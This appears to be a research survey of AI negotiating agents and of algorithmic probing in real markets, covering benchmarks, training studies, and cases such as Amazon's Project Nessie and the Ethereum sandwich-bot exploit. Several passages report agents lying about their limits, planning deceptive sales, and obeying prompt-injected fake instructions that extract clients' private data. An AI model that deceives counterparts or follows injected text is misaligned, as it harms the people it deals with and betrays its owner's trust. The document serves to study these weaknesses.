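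Li and colleagues also asked what each agent thought its counterpart believed about it. These answers matched the counterpart's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that agents follow the conversation better than they infer the preferences behind it. But one model answered for both sides, so the match may partly reflect that model interpreting the same transcript consistently.

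The negotiators reached agreement 96% of the time, but they missed easy gains. Each negotiation included one term on which both sides wanted the same thing, but 77% of the deals failed to give it to them. A random choice among the deals acceptable to both sides would have done about as well. More accurate beliefs were only weakly linked to better deals. The half of negotiations with more accurate beliefs lost 20.0% of the available joint value, compared with 21.3% in the other half.

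### Testing offers against a simulated counterpart

An agent can also leave part of the decision to a procedure outside the model. Liu and colleagues' agent tests five options against an imitation of its counterpart, and software around the model picks the one with the highest simulated profit, so the model never has to turn a belief into a choice by itself.

Liu and colleagues first checked whether ordinary agents learn from experience. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, negotiated 20 times in a row with a full record of their earlier talks. The buyer would pay up to $63 and the seller's cost was $43. For most combinations of instructions, the agent's average profit was about the same in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

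They then compared several ways of using extra computation, with older models against a Gemini counterpart. The table shows the change in each model's score when it haggled over a price:

| Model and role | Step-by-step reasoning | Five options, scored by the same model | Five options, tested by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
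| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +4.1 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | not available | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | not available | +10.6 | +14.7 |

Simulation gave the largest gain in every row, although the averages cover only ten runs and have margins of error of about 1.5 to 3 points. Step-by-step reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others. When Liu and colleagues asked a model to do the whole procedure in one long chain of reasoning, it usually gained less than with separate simulations.

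Some of the gain came from drafting several moves and comparing them, rather than from modelling the counterpart. As a seller, Qwen3 improved almost as much when it scored its five options itself, without simulating any replies. When Qwen3 was the buyer, simulating replies more than doubled the gain, which is better evidence that predicting them was useful. The imitation of the counterpart also ranked moves better as the record of past negotiations grew.

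### Training a buyer to bargain

Training can change how a model bargains without any extra procedure. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, researchers trained Qwen3-30B, a 2025 model, as a buyer against an untrained copy of itself as the seller. The two haggled over 802 Amazon products. For each deal, the buyer received a reward of

(buyer's budget − price) / (buyer's budget − seller's cost)

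which is the share of the surplus it captured. Walking away earned 0, and offering more than its budget earned −1. When the budget was below the seller's cost, the formula used the size of the difference, so any deal earned a negative reward.

The buyer first learned to open with much lower offers, then went so low that many negotiations failed. It raised its opening offers slightly and began to close more deals. Later it lowered them again while still closing about 90% of possible deals, in longer conversations. The researchers attribute this last improvement to better persuasion, though persistence may also have contributed.

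With an item listed at $70 and a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered its full budget. The trained model opened at $10 to "test the seller's flexibility", then moved to $25 and $30. It falsely told the seller it could not go above $30 and got the item for that price.

The researchers tested the buyer on 128 new products, including with sellers told to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost everything:

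| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.37 |

The comparison with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5.4 ranked only eleventh of the 13 models in TERMS-Bench. The trained buyer's score of 0.41 against a GPT-5.4 seller is also ambiguous, because the paper reports it both as the buyer's average over all negotiations and as its share of the surplus in completed deals. These figures should differ, since only 75% of negotiations ended in a deal. If 0.41 is the share in completed deals, the overall average would be about 0.31. The same correction would lower GPT-5.4's score as a buyer from 0.18 to about 0.17, so the trained buyer would still be well ahead.

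### What could explain the conflicting results

In TERMS-Bench and in Cosentino and colleagues' study, giving agents better information often helped them little. When Liu and colleagues and the training study changed how agents choose their moves, the agents earned more. Although the studies measure different things, both results are consistent with current models being held back mainly by how they act on what they know.

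The training study isn't clear evidence that inferring a seller's position helps a buyer. Its reward depended on the price and on keeping to the rules, not on whether the buyer inferred that position correctly. A buyer could score well with one fixed policy of opening very low and conceding slowly, especially against accommodating sellers. The much lower score against unyielding sellers is consistent with a fixed policy, but also with a buyer that infers sellers' positions well and finds little room to bargain.

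The tasks differ too. In the training study, the seller's cost is the only hidden fact that affects the surplus, and a lower price is always better for the buyer. In a negotiation over ten terms, an agent has to decide which concessions to trade and keep track of them over many turns. Liu and colleagues' agents could learn from up to 19 earlier negotiations with the same counterpart, while Cosentino's agents met each counterpart only once. In RevengeBench, models that received an opponent's recovered code did win more often, but they could turn that code into a program and improve it over several rounds.

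Model age alone can't explain the conflict. The models that gained from simulation date from 2024 and 2025, as do those that failed to benefit from information. Claude Opus 4.7 is newer than all of them, and it gained almost nothing from the correct probabilities.

A direct test would be to tell the trained buyer the seller's true cost and measure how much more it earns. A large gain would show that the buyer can use this information and had not already fully inferred it. If the buyer earned about the same, it either had already inferred the cost or ignores it. Changing the seller's cost while keeping its messages and early offers the same could help distinguish these cases, because a buyer that relies on inference would then make predictable mistakes.

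## How have trading and pricing algorithms been probed in real markets?

The negotiations in the previous section took place in researchers' tests, but companies and traders have probed one another's software in real markets for well over a decade, and a few of these episodes have reached the courts. The software is usually simpler than a language-model agent. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, distinguishes *programmatic traders*, which are bots that follow fixed rules, from agents that plan and negotiate for themselves. Much of the public record comes from complaints and indictments, which give one side's allegations.

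### Raising a price to see who follows

Many online shops use software that matches rivals' prices, and it can follow increases as well as cuts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, alleges that Amazon worked out where its rivals' software would follow an increase and used that knowledge to raise prices. The FTC sued in September 2023, and the judge set the trial for February 2027.

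The complaint, as summarised by Insurance Journal (2023), alleges that Amazon began testing in 2010 whether other online retailers tracked its prices, and found that they reliably did on certain products. ABC17 News' *Amazon algorithm juiced prices, cost US consumers $1 billion* reports from the same complaint that Amazon allegedly started using a tool called Project Nessie in 2014 to identify those products. Nessie predicted which items rivals would match, raised Amazon's price on them, and kept the higher price if the rivals followed. It therefore needed to learn only how a rival would respond to a price increase, not the rival's costs or lowest price.

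This kind of test is cheap because the seller can reverse it. Suppose Amazon and one rival both sell an item for $20 that costs them $15, and each sells 100 a day. Amazon raises its price to $22. On the first day, before the rival's software reacts, 60 of Amazon's customers buy elsewhere, so Amazon earns $280 instead of $500. If the rival doesn't follow, Amazon restores the old price and has lost $220. If the rival follows and shoppers keep buying, Amazon earns $700 a day, which is $200 more than before. That adds $6,000 over the next 30 days, so the test is worth running if the chance that the rival follows is more than about 4%.

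The rival in this example also earns $700 a day after it follows Amazon's price increase. Amazon profits from the rival's predictable software without hurting the rival. The harm falls on shoppers, who each pay $2 more, and a measure of the rival's exploitability would not capture it.

The FTC puts Amazon's gain from Nessie at more than $1 billion. According to Publishers Weekly's *Taking a Closer Look at the FTC Lawsuit Against Amazon* (2023), the figure comes from Amazon's own calculation of Nessie's extra profit from 2016 through 2018. It excludes whatever rivals earned by following Amazon's prices. The complaint also alleges that Amazon turned Nessie off during periods of outside scrutiny and back on afterwards.

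Amazon told Fortune (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie, which its spokesperson said was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. Courthouse News quotes the company as adding that the project ran for a few years on a subset of products, didn't work as intended, and ended several years ago. That account is hard to reconcile with the FTC's complaint, which quotes Amazon calling Nessie "an incredible success", according to GeekWire.

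In GeekWire's *FTC alleges Amazon tested price increases as part of secret Project Nessie*, former employees describe a problem that fits Amazon's explanation. In their example, Target cuts a price for a sale, and Amazon and other shops match it. When the sale ends, the other shops keep the low price because they are still matching one another. One shop has to raise its price first, and it helps to know which others will follow. The FTC's and Amazon's accounts therefore both imply that Amazon predicted its rivals' responses. They differ over where prices ended up, and records of each product's price before the cut and after Nessie's increase could help settle that.

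The complaint describes a second Amazon algorithm that never changes a price first. It matches rivals' increases and cuts to the penny, so a shop that offers a discount gains no lasting advantage over Amazon. A rival that tests the algorithm with a price cut soon learns how it responds, and the FTC alleges that Amazon wants rivals to be able to predict this response.

Smaller sellers can use the same idea. Leon Musolff (2022), in *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion*, studied sellers on Amazon's marketplace who use repricing software. Prices fell significantly when sellers first automated, because the programs undercut one another. But some programs used a "resetting" strategy, regularly raising their price to get competitors to raise theirs, and Musolff found that it worked.

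Suppose two sellers' programs repeatedly undercut each other by a cent until both reach a $15 floor. One then jumps to $20. The other still undercuts by a cent, so it moves to $19.99, and both prices slowly fall again. The seller that jumps loses sales until the other responds, but it can limit the loss by jumping at night, when few people are shopping. The programs don't need to communicate or have any information about why the other's price changed. The first jump is a probe that tests whether the other program will follow, and once the seller knows it will, it can use later jumps to raise the other's price.

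### Baiting bots that trade ahead of others

Pricing software that raises its prices when a rival does may not harm its owner. But in April 2023, operators of cryptocurrency trading bots lost about $25 million in 12 seconds because two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, had worked out how the bots would respond to certain trades.

The bots made *sandwich trades* on Ethereum, a public ledger for cryptocurrency transactions. New transactions wait in a public queue before they enter the ledger. A bot that sees someone about to buy a coin can buy it first, let that person's purchase push the price up, and then sell. The plan depends on the three trades happening in that order.

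A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a trading pool holds 1,000 coins and $1,000, and sets its prices so that the number of coins multiplied by the number of dollars stays the same. Someone posts an order to buy coins with $1,000, and a bot spends $1,000 to get in first. The table leaves out fees:

| Step | The expected order goes through | Someone replaces it with a sale |
|---|---|---|
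| Bot spends $1,000 | It gets 500 coins | It gets 500 coins |
| Middle trade | The other buyer spends $1,000 | The attacker sells 4,500 coins for $1,800 |
| Bot sells its 500 coins | It gets $1,800 | It gets $18 |
| Bot's result | Gains $800 | Loses $982 |

Without the bot's money in the pool, the attacker's 4,500 coins would have sold for only $818. The attacker receives $982 more because of the bot's money, and the bot loses the same amount.

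To do this, someone has to change the order of trades after the bots have committed. Transactions enter Ethereum's ledger in blocks, and the network picks a *validator* at random to propose each one. Most validators used an add-on called MEV-Boost. Specialised builders assembled the blocks, and an intermediary called a relay showed the validator only a summary, which it had to sign before it could see the trades. *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024) recounts the indictment's allegations. The brothers posted eight "lure transactions" that they expected the bots to sandwich. When one of their own validators was chosen, it sent the relay a false signature, and the relay released the contents of the block. The brothers let the bots' purchases go through but replaced the lures with sales of their own coins. According to the indictment, the coins the bots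 had bought were then effectively worthless.

The MEV-Boost code the brothers needed to understand was public, but they had to probe the bots to learn their private trading rules. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* alleges that the brothers spent months planning and learned how their targets traded. Kessler (2024) reports that the indictment also mentions test transactions, which the brothers allegedly used to find out what best attracted such bots. These tests came before the eight lures, which were meant to trigger behaviour the brothers already expected.

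A test trade costs little, since the worst outcome is usually that a bot sandwiches it and the sender gets a poor price. The rest of the plan needed more capital. ForkLog reports that the brothers acquired 16 validators, with deposits of 529.5 ether, then worth about $880,000. A validator can get its deposit back, but the network can take part of it if the validator breaks the protocol.

According to the indictment, the bots' instructions included safeguards: their purchases should go ahead only if the lure, and then their own sale, came immediately afterwards. The defence pointed out that the indictment never explained why the purchases went ahead anyway. The bots had still committed very large sums on terms they could no longer control. In one example that prosecutors used at trial, a bot swapped $2.3 million for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu tokens (Chowdhary, 2026, *The 12-Second Relay Bug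 Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*).

The government charged the brothers with wire fraud and two conspiracies. Prosecutors told the jury that the brothers had used deception to carry out a "bait and switch". Blockworks reports that the defence compared the trades to stealing a base in baseball. The defence argued that wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, and that the brothers never communicated with the bots' owners. It said the bots lost money through their own programmed trades, which were meant to profit at other users' expense. It also cited earlier traps for sandwich bots, including a 2021 CoinDesk report of a trader who made $250,000 from one. The defence accepted that conduct the code allows could still be illegal, for example if a regulation forbade it.

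The jury deadlocked in November 2025. At a later hearing, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*, a defence lawyer compared James Peraire-Bueno to Avraham Eisenberg, who had also made millions from a design flaw in crypto software and been acquitted. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges. The false signature covered a summary with two important fields set to zero, but the relay never checked those fields. Clarke found that the false information "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient" and so could not be material. The money-laundering charge failed with the fraud charges, and there will be no retrial.

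The judgment does not make such schemes legal in general. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes Clarke as writing that the question was not whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". Her reasoning also depended on Ethereum having no terms of use and none of the safeguards of a regulated exchange.

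### Minimum prices based on a bidder's own bids

The brothers had to test the bots to learn how they traded, but an advertising exchange gets similar information about its customers because it sees all their bids. When someone opens a web page, advertisers' software bids for the space in an auction that takes a fraction of a second. In a second-price auction, honest bids are safe only if they don't affect later prices, but the exchange can use past bids to set a *reserve price*, a minimum that the winner must pay even if the second-highest bid is lower.

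Suppose an advertiser values each slot at $10, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be $2 or $6. If the advertiser bids $10, it always wins, pays an average of $4 and gains $6. The exchange then starts setting a personal reserve price for this advertiser at 80% of its usual bid:

| Usual bid | Reserve price | Slots won | Average gain per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | $8.00 | All | $2.00 |
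| $6.01 | $4.81 | All | $4.60 |
| $2.01 | $1.61 | Half | $4.00 |

The honest bidder now pays $8 every time. It would do better to bid just over $6, which would still beat every rival and would lead the exchange to set a lower reserve price. This is the ratchet effect again, with past bids in place of past output. The bidder can protect itself only if it knows the rule. If it believes it is in an ordinary second-price auction, it will keep bidding $10 and assume that competition has become stronger.

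Texas and a group of other states sued Google over its advertising business in 2020. They allege that a programme called Reserve Price Optimisation used advertisers' past bids to set individual minimum prices on Google's exchange, while Google led advertisers to believe they could safely bid what a slot was worth to them. Google disputes the states' case. In a separate case brought by the US government, a federal judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two advertising-technology markets, but that ruling dealt largely with how Google tied its exchange to its software for publishers.

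Google's ad exchange switched to first-price auctions in 2019, so winners now pay what they bid. This gives advertisers a reason to bid less than what an ad slot is worth to them, whether or not the exchange studies their past bids. Their bids are therefore a weaker guide to the most they would pay, although the exchange can still try to estimate it.

### Finding a hidden order

On a stock exchange, traders can see the *order book*, a list of the prices at which others are offering to buy and sell. A fund that wants to buy a lot of shares won't want its order seen, because sellers would raise their prices. Many exchanges therefore let it place an order that the book doesn't display. Other traders can still detect that order by *pinging*, or sending a small order to see whether it trades with a hidden one.

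Suppose the best displayed prices are $10.00 to buy and $10.10 to sell, and a fund has a hidden order to buy 50,000 shares at $10.06. A trader offers to sell 100 shares at $10.05 and tells the exchange to cancel the offer if nobody takes it immediately. The shares sell at $10.06, the hidden order's price. Without a hidden order, the offer would have been canceled, so the trader now knows that a hidden buyer exists and what it is bidding, but not how many shares it wants. If hidden orders in this stock are always for either 100 shares or 50,000, a second sale at the same price shows that this one is for 50,000. If the trader has to buy back its 200 shares at $10.10, the two probes cost it $8.

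The trader still has to guess whether the fund will raise its bid. If the trader buys 5,000 shares at $10.10 and the fund later raises its bid to $10.15, the trader makes $250 by selling to the fund. If the fund stays at $10.06, the trader can sell at that price and lose $200. Including the cost of the probes, the trader needs about a 46% chance of a higher bid to break even. It learned the fund's current price from the hidden order, but not the highest price the fund would pay, so it has to estimate that chance from what it knows about how such funds behave.

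The fund can make probing more expensive by accepting only trades of at least 1,000 shares. The 100-share offers would then fail to detect its order, and two successful probes would cost $80 instead of $8. The US Securities and Exchange Commission discussed pinging in a 2010 review of the stock market and asked whether it should restrict trading strategies that detect large orders and trade ahead of them.

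*Spoofing* also uses orders to exploit other traders' software, but it works by giving that software false information. Unlike a pinging trader, who will honour an offer if someone accepts it, a spoofer hopes nobody will accept. Suppose a trader wants to buy 1,000 shares cheaply. It displays an order to sell 20,000 at $10.09, which it intends to cancel before anyone can accept. Other traders' programs treat this as a sign of heavy selling and lower their asking prices to $10.04. The trader then buys its 1,000 shares for $60 less than they would have cost before and cancels the large order.

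Cancelled orders alone don't show whether a trader was pinging or spoofing, because traders routinely cancel genuine orders and most pings that find nothing also end in a cancellation. The difference is the trader's intent. Spoofing is illegal on US commodities exchanges, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Individuals Charged With Deceptive Trading Practices Executed on U.S. Commodities Markets* announced spoofing charges against seven people.

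The eight lure transactions in the Ethereum case resemble spoofing, since the brothers allegedly posted them to attract the bots and then replaced them. Prosecutors also made this comparison. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), which lobbies for decentralised finance, replied in a proposed brief supporting the brothers that spoofing convictions rest on traders' agreement to follow exchange rules requiring honest orders. Ethereum had no such rules. Clarke likewise found no misrepresentations in the brothers' transactions and noted that no market rules prohibited them.

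### How the cases compare

| Target | What the prober learned | Cost of probing | How the target could adapt | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival shops' pricing software | Whether it follows an increase | Lost sales until the price goes back down | Stop following, but following may be profitable | The FTC alleges unfair competition; trial set for February 2027 |
| Sandwich bots | Which trades attract them | Small test trades, with about $880,000 in deposits for the full scheme | Change the bots' rules or fix the relay | Acquittal in November 2026 |
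| Advertisers' bidding software | What each advertiser will pay | Nothing extra, because bids arrive anyway | Bid less, if the advertiser knows about the rule | States allege that Google misled advertisers |
| Hidden stock orders | That a large order exists, and its current price | A few dollars | Refuse small trades | Pinging uses genuine offers; spoofing is illegal on commodities exchanges |

Probing cost little in all four cases compared with what the prober could gain. The targets didn't disguise their responses, because they followed fixed rules or, in the advertisers' case, allegedly didn't know that their bids would affect later prices. They could have resisted without sophisticated methods, but only if they had known that someone was testing them. Flashbots, the organisation behind MEV-Boost, released an update to block the exploit soon after its discovery, according to Axios' *DOJ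 busts two brothers for complex $25M Ethereum exploit* (2024), but the bot operators had already lost their money.

The legal disputes have mostly concerned what the prober did with its knowledge, or what it led others to believe. The FTC objects to the price increases that followed Amazon's tests, and the states object to what Google allegedly told advertisers. The brothers' tests helped prosecutors show planning, but to prove fraud they still needed to show a false statement that mattered to its recipient.

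## When does probing lead to manipulation, and how vulnerable are agents?

Judge Clarke acquitted the brothers in the Ethereum case largely because their false information had not changed its recipient's behaviour. A similar test helps separate probing from manipulation in a negotiation. Suppose a buyer would pay $100 and the seller's limit is $60. The buyer's agent could learn the limit, or get around it, in four ways:

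| Act | What the buyer's agent does |
|---|---|
| Inference | Sees the asking price fall from $100 to $90 to $82.50 and calculates a limit of $60 |
| Pretext | Asks for the seller's lowest price, supposedly to fill in an insurance form |
| Planted belief | Falsely says that another seller has offered the same item for $65 |
| Injection | Sends text that looks like an order from the marketplace to accept $50 |

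Inference uses only what the seller chose to reveal. A pretext also gets true information, but the seller reveals it because the buyer lied about why it was asking. When the buyer plants a false belief, it relies on the seller to reason from that belief. A seller that thinks a rival is offering the item for $65 has good reason to lower its price, and it goes wrong only because that offer doesn't exist.

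Injection bypasses that reasoning. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and its counterpart's messages as text. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but a model sometimes follows a message that only looks like an instruction. A human seller would usually see that a buyer has no authority to order a sale.

### Is a bluff a lie?

*Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (Albert Carr, 1968) compares business to poker, where players may bluff but may not mark the cards, and nobody judges a bluff by the standards of friendship. Carr argued that business also has its own rules, and that a false statement isn't a lie if everyone involved knows not to expect the truth.

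The opposing view is that deception is wrong even in bargaining, because it uses another person's judgement against them. Nobody can knowingly agree to a particular deception, since it works only if they don't recognise it. Critics of Carr also point out that poker players choose to play, while most people have to buy things and earn a living.

Under both views, inference is acceptable and injection is wrong, being closer to cheating than to bluffing. The views differ mainly on false statements. Suppose the buyer's agent, which may spend up to $100, writes that its owner can't go above $70. The buyer has rehearsed with copies of the seller's model and found that the model usually accepts such statements.

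Carr argued that a bluff isn't a lie because nobody expects the truth, but this seller's agent does expect it. He could reply that the agent's owner knew buyers understate their budgets and sent it to bargain anyway. That defence would have to rest on the owner's consent, and an owner who doesn't know how trusting the agent is has consented to less than a poker player has.

The opposing view makes the statement easy to condemn, but it is harder to apply to more ordinary cases. If the seller's agent ignored every stated budget, the same statement would mislead nobody, and it would be hard to say what harm it did. People who hold this view also have to explain why a buyer willing to pay $100 may offer $60, since that can create a false impression too. The usual answer is that making an offer isn't a claim about the buyer's limit.

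The two views therefore differ least when the counterpart discounts what it hears. The comparison with poker does little to justify a false statement that the prober picks because it knows the counterpart will believe it. The American Bar Association's rules for lawyers instead distinguish statements by subject. They forbid false statements of material fact. A comment to the rules ordinarily exempts claims about what settlement would be acceptable, but it doesn't exempt an invented rival offer.

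The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, offers a stricter standard. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, turned five duties from that law into tests for negotiating agents. Confidentiality forbids an agent from revealing its owner's limit, and candour forbids it from making false factual claims on the owner's behalf. An agent that follows both can refuse to state the owner's limit but can't state a false one.

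### Losing money without being deceived

Almost all the evidence on agents' vulnerability comes from simulations with no real money at stake. The main exceptions are Anthropic's office markets and a shop in a newsroom.

An agent can bargain so badly that nobody needs to trick it. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested agents in auctions, markets and games about paying for shared goods. In these settings, researchers can compare an agent's results with a calculated equilibrium and test it against rational and hostile opponents. The agents conceded too much, gave too much weight to the first number mentioned, and yielded to pressure. They often produced wasteful outcomes even in simple games.

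Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found in *Magentic Marketplace* that a business can exploit customers' agents just by answering quickly. They simulated a market in which these agents looked for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for one of the proposals. The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, so a business with worse food or higher prices could win these customers without lying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every deceptive tactic in the study, but in some conditions it accepted the first proposal every time.

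Friendliness is another honest way to influence an agent. In February 2025, MIT researchers ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and every agent negotiated with every other. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that the competition produced more than 180,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental contract and a job. Cold and ruthless agents tended to do worse because more of their negotiations ended without a deal, though many entrants had expected ruthless agents to win.

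An earlier version of the study, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), covered about 120,000 negotiations and used a language model to score each set of instructions for warmth from 0 to 100. Warm agents reached more deals but claimed less for themselves in those deals, while dominant agents claimed more. In negotiations over several terms, the extra deals more than made up for the smaller shares. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so a stronger model might respond differently to warmth.

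### What it costs to reveal a limit

Liu measured how much an agent loses by stating its limit in a single sentence. The test covers 252 situations, such as disputing a bill or selling a bicycle, and runs each one against seven counterpart tactics. The counterpart is a program with fixed rules, so Liu can replay an episode with that sentence added and attribute the change in outcome to it.

A careful rule-based agent captured an average of 70% of the available gain. When Liu added the sentence without changing the agent's strategy, the agent captured nothing, because every deal was exactly at its limit. Liu then added a similar sentence to the first message of two small language models. In cases where the model had kept its limit secret and reached a deal both times, the sentence reduced its share of the available gain by 30 to 32 percentage points.

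The drop to zero occurs because Liu built the counterpart to offer exactly the stated limit and refuse to move. The result shows how much disclosing a limit hurts an agent when its opponent uses the information perfectly, which Liu notes today's language-model counterparts often fail to do.

Across 17 open-weight models, agents revealed their limits in about a third of episodes on average, ranging from 2% to 80% depending on the model. For example, when an internet provider's agent offered a $140 credit, Gemma-4-26B asked for $165 but threatened a formal complaint unless the two sides agreed on at least $145, and it got $145.

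Agents mostly gave away their limits without being tricked. In one of Liu's tactics, the counterpart either asked for a sensitive fact on a pretext or probed directly for the limit. Compared with a cooperative counterpart, this raised the share of episodes in which agents disclosed their limit by only 1 percentage point. Pretexts were a greater threat to other private information. For example, Gemma-4-31B supplied the last four digits of its client's Social Security number when the counterpart said it needed them for security. Depending on the model, agents gave the counterpart what it wanted in 2% to 56% of these episodes.

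In 16 of the 17 models, agents revealed their secret limit more often than they accepted a deal beyond it. Liu ran the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low, and tested none of the leading commercial models, so these rates may not apply to the strongest agents.

### Do lies pay?

Language models have trouble using knowledge of a counterpart's limit, even though it should be a large advantage. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over ten cheap groceries, such as rice and soap. Both sides named a price and sent a message in each round, for up to six rounds. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some negotiations, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only the range containing its counterpart's limit.

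A separate model, GPT-5.2, then rated the informed agent's honesty about its own limit. On this scale, 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, 2 is withholding information without lying, and 4 is full openness. A score between 1 and 2 therefore means that the agent usually misled its counterpart but did not always do so. The table shows the share of the surplus that the informed side captured:

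| Model on both sides | Informed seller's share | Informed buyer's share | Average honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | 1.2 |

The informed agents misled their counterparts and still got less than half of the surplus. When both sides knew both limits, they split it almost evenly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed agents opened with ambitious prices and the informed ones moved towards those prices. The deception failed even though the uninformed agents were not especially suspicious, scoring slightly above neutral for trusting what they heard. The car sellers in the previous section that knew their buyers' priorities had the same problem.

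Training removed this weakness. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small 2025 model, with its share of the surplus as the only goal and no reward for lying. A trained buyer that knew both limits moved the price in its favour by 45% of the surplus. Trained sellers moved it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. Against the seller trained with the more effective method, the untrained buyer paid more than its own limit on average.

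The trained agents' honesty scores also fell, by 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers. The buyer in the previous section that falsely claimed it couldn't go above $30 had also learned from a reward based only on price and rules. But the extra profit may come more from tougher offers than from better lies. In one example from the paper, a model that had learned both roles by bargaining against itself wrote messages almost as bland as before training, but its offers went past the counterpart's limit. The model also closed fewer deals, which lowered the two sides' combined gain by up to 14% of the surplus.

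In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied lies about quality. Sellers in their simulated shop chose whether to make good or poor items and which quality to advertise. The platform fixed the prices, so a seller earned $4 on a good item, $1 on a poor item sold honestly, and $6 on a poor item sold as good. A deceived buyer lost $4 and could respond only with a bad rating.

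Before acting, the sellers answered questions about their plans. All of them planned to cheat near the end, when a bad rating would no longer hurt them, and 63% planned to come back under a new identity. The questions may have suggested some of these schemes. The sellers' actions were less extreme than their plans, with about 46 of 357 sales (13%) being deceptive. The share fell to 3% when sellers could back their claims with a deposit they would lose for lying.

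The amount of cheating also depended on the set-up. In another part of the study, sellers could message one another and received news of higher fees, a price war or heavy debts. Lei and colleagues expected this pressure to encourage fraud, but without deposits there were only 7 to 10 deceptive sales. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an older model, and each condition had only five runs. The study shows that agents can find ways to abuse a rating system without being told to, but it gives little idea of how often they would.

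### False credentials and injected instructions

Bansal and colleagues compared ordinary dishonest marketing with prompt injection. Some businesses in their market claimed awards they hadn't won, invented customer reviews or warned of food poisoning at rivals. Others hid fake system instructions in their descriptions, and a stronger version presented these instructions as an emergency. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the dishonest business.

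| Customer's model | Dishonest marketing | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | An average of 1.6 payments with the stronger version, in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Payments rose | Often captured every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Payments rose, especially with false awards and reviews | Often captured every payment |

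These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Liu's tests suggest that injection still works on many newer ones. Agents followed injected instructions in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained them. In one episode, a message posing as an automated compliance check asked for a client's passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B provided both. Injection raised by 16 percentage points the share of episodes in which an agent failed its owner. False urgency and invented policies had no clear effect.

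The models that followed injected instructions most often were not the weakest overall. Gemma-4-E2B, one of the smallest models in the test, followed them least often, at 5%, while the larger Qwen3.5-9B followed them most often. This may be because an agent has to be good at following instructions before injected ones can hijack it.

In MIT's competition, too, an agent used injected text to try to make its counterparts reveal their private information, and it was among the agents that claimed the most value for themselves. It did not win the overall prize, which also depended on the impression an agent left and the value it created for both sides. The winner reasoned through its goals, possible concessions and the counterpart's priorities before making an offer.

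Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked the agent running a shop in their newsroom into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish (PYMNTS, *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*, 2026). This shows that manipulating an agent can cause real losses, but the manipulators were human and had plenty of time to experiment.

### Do stronger agents take money from the users of weaker ones?

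If agents differ this much, people with better agents might steadily take money from everyone else. That would happen only if better agents get better prices, their advantage comes from general capability, the stronger side gains what the weaker side loses, and people keep using agents that cost them money.

There is good evidence that different agents get different prices. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over real products, including cars, houses and electronics. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that, compared with negotiations between equally strong agents, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2%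 more and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit.

Those two figures are closer than they look because one is a percentage of the price and the other is a percentage of the profit. If an item sells for $100 and costs the seller $85, a 2% change in price is $2, or 13% of the seller's $15 profit. The comparison also covers only 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed, and the weaker models were already old in 2025.

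Anthropic found a larger effect in its office market, where the stronger model paid $2.45 less as a buyer, about a fifth of the median price. The belongings and their owners were real, but the price gap comes from deals that nobody carried out, because people exchanged only the goods traded in a run where everyone had the stronger model.

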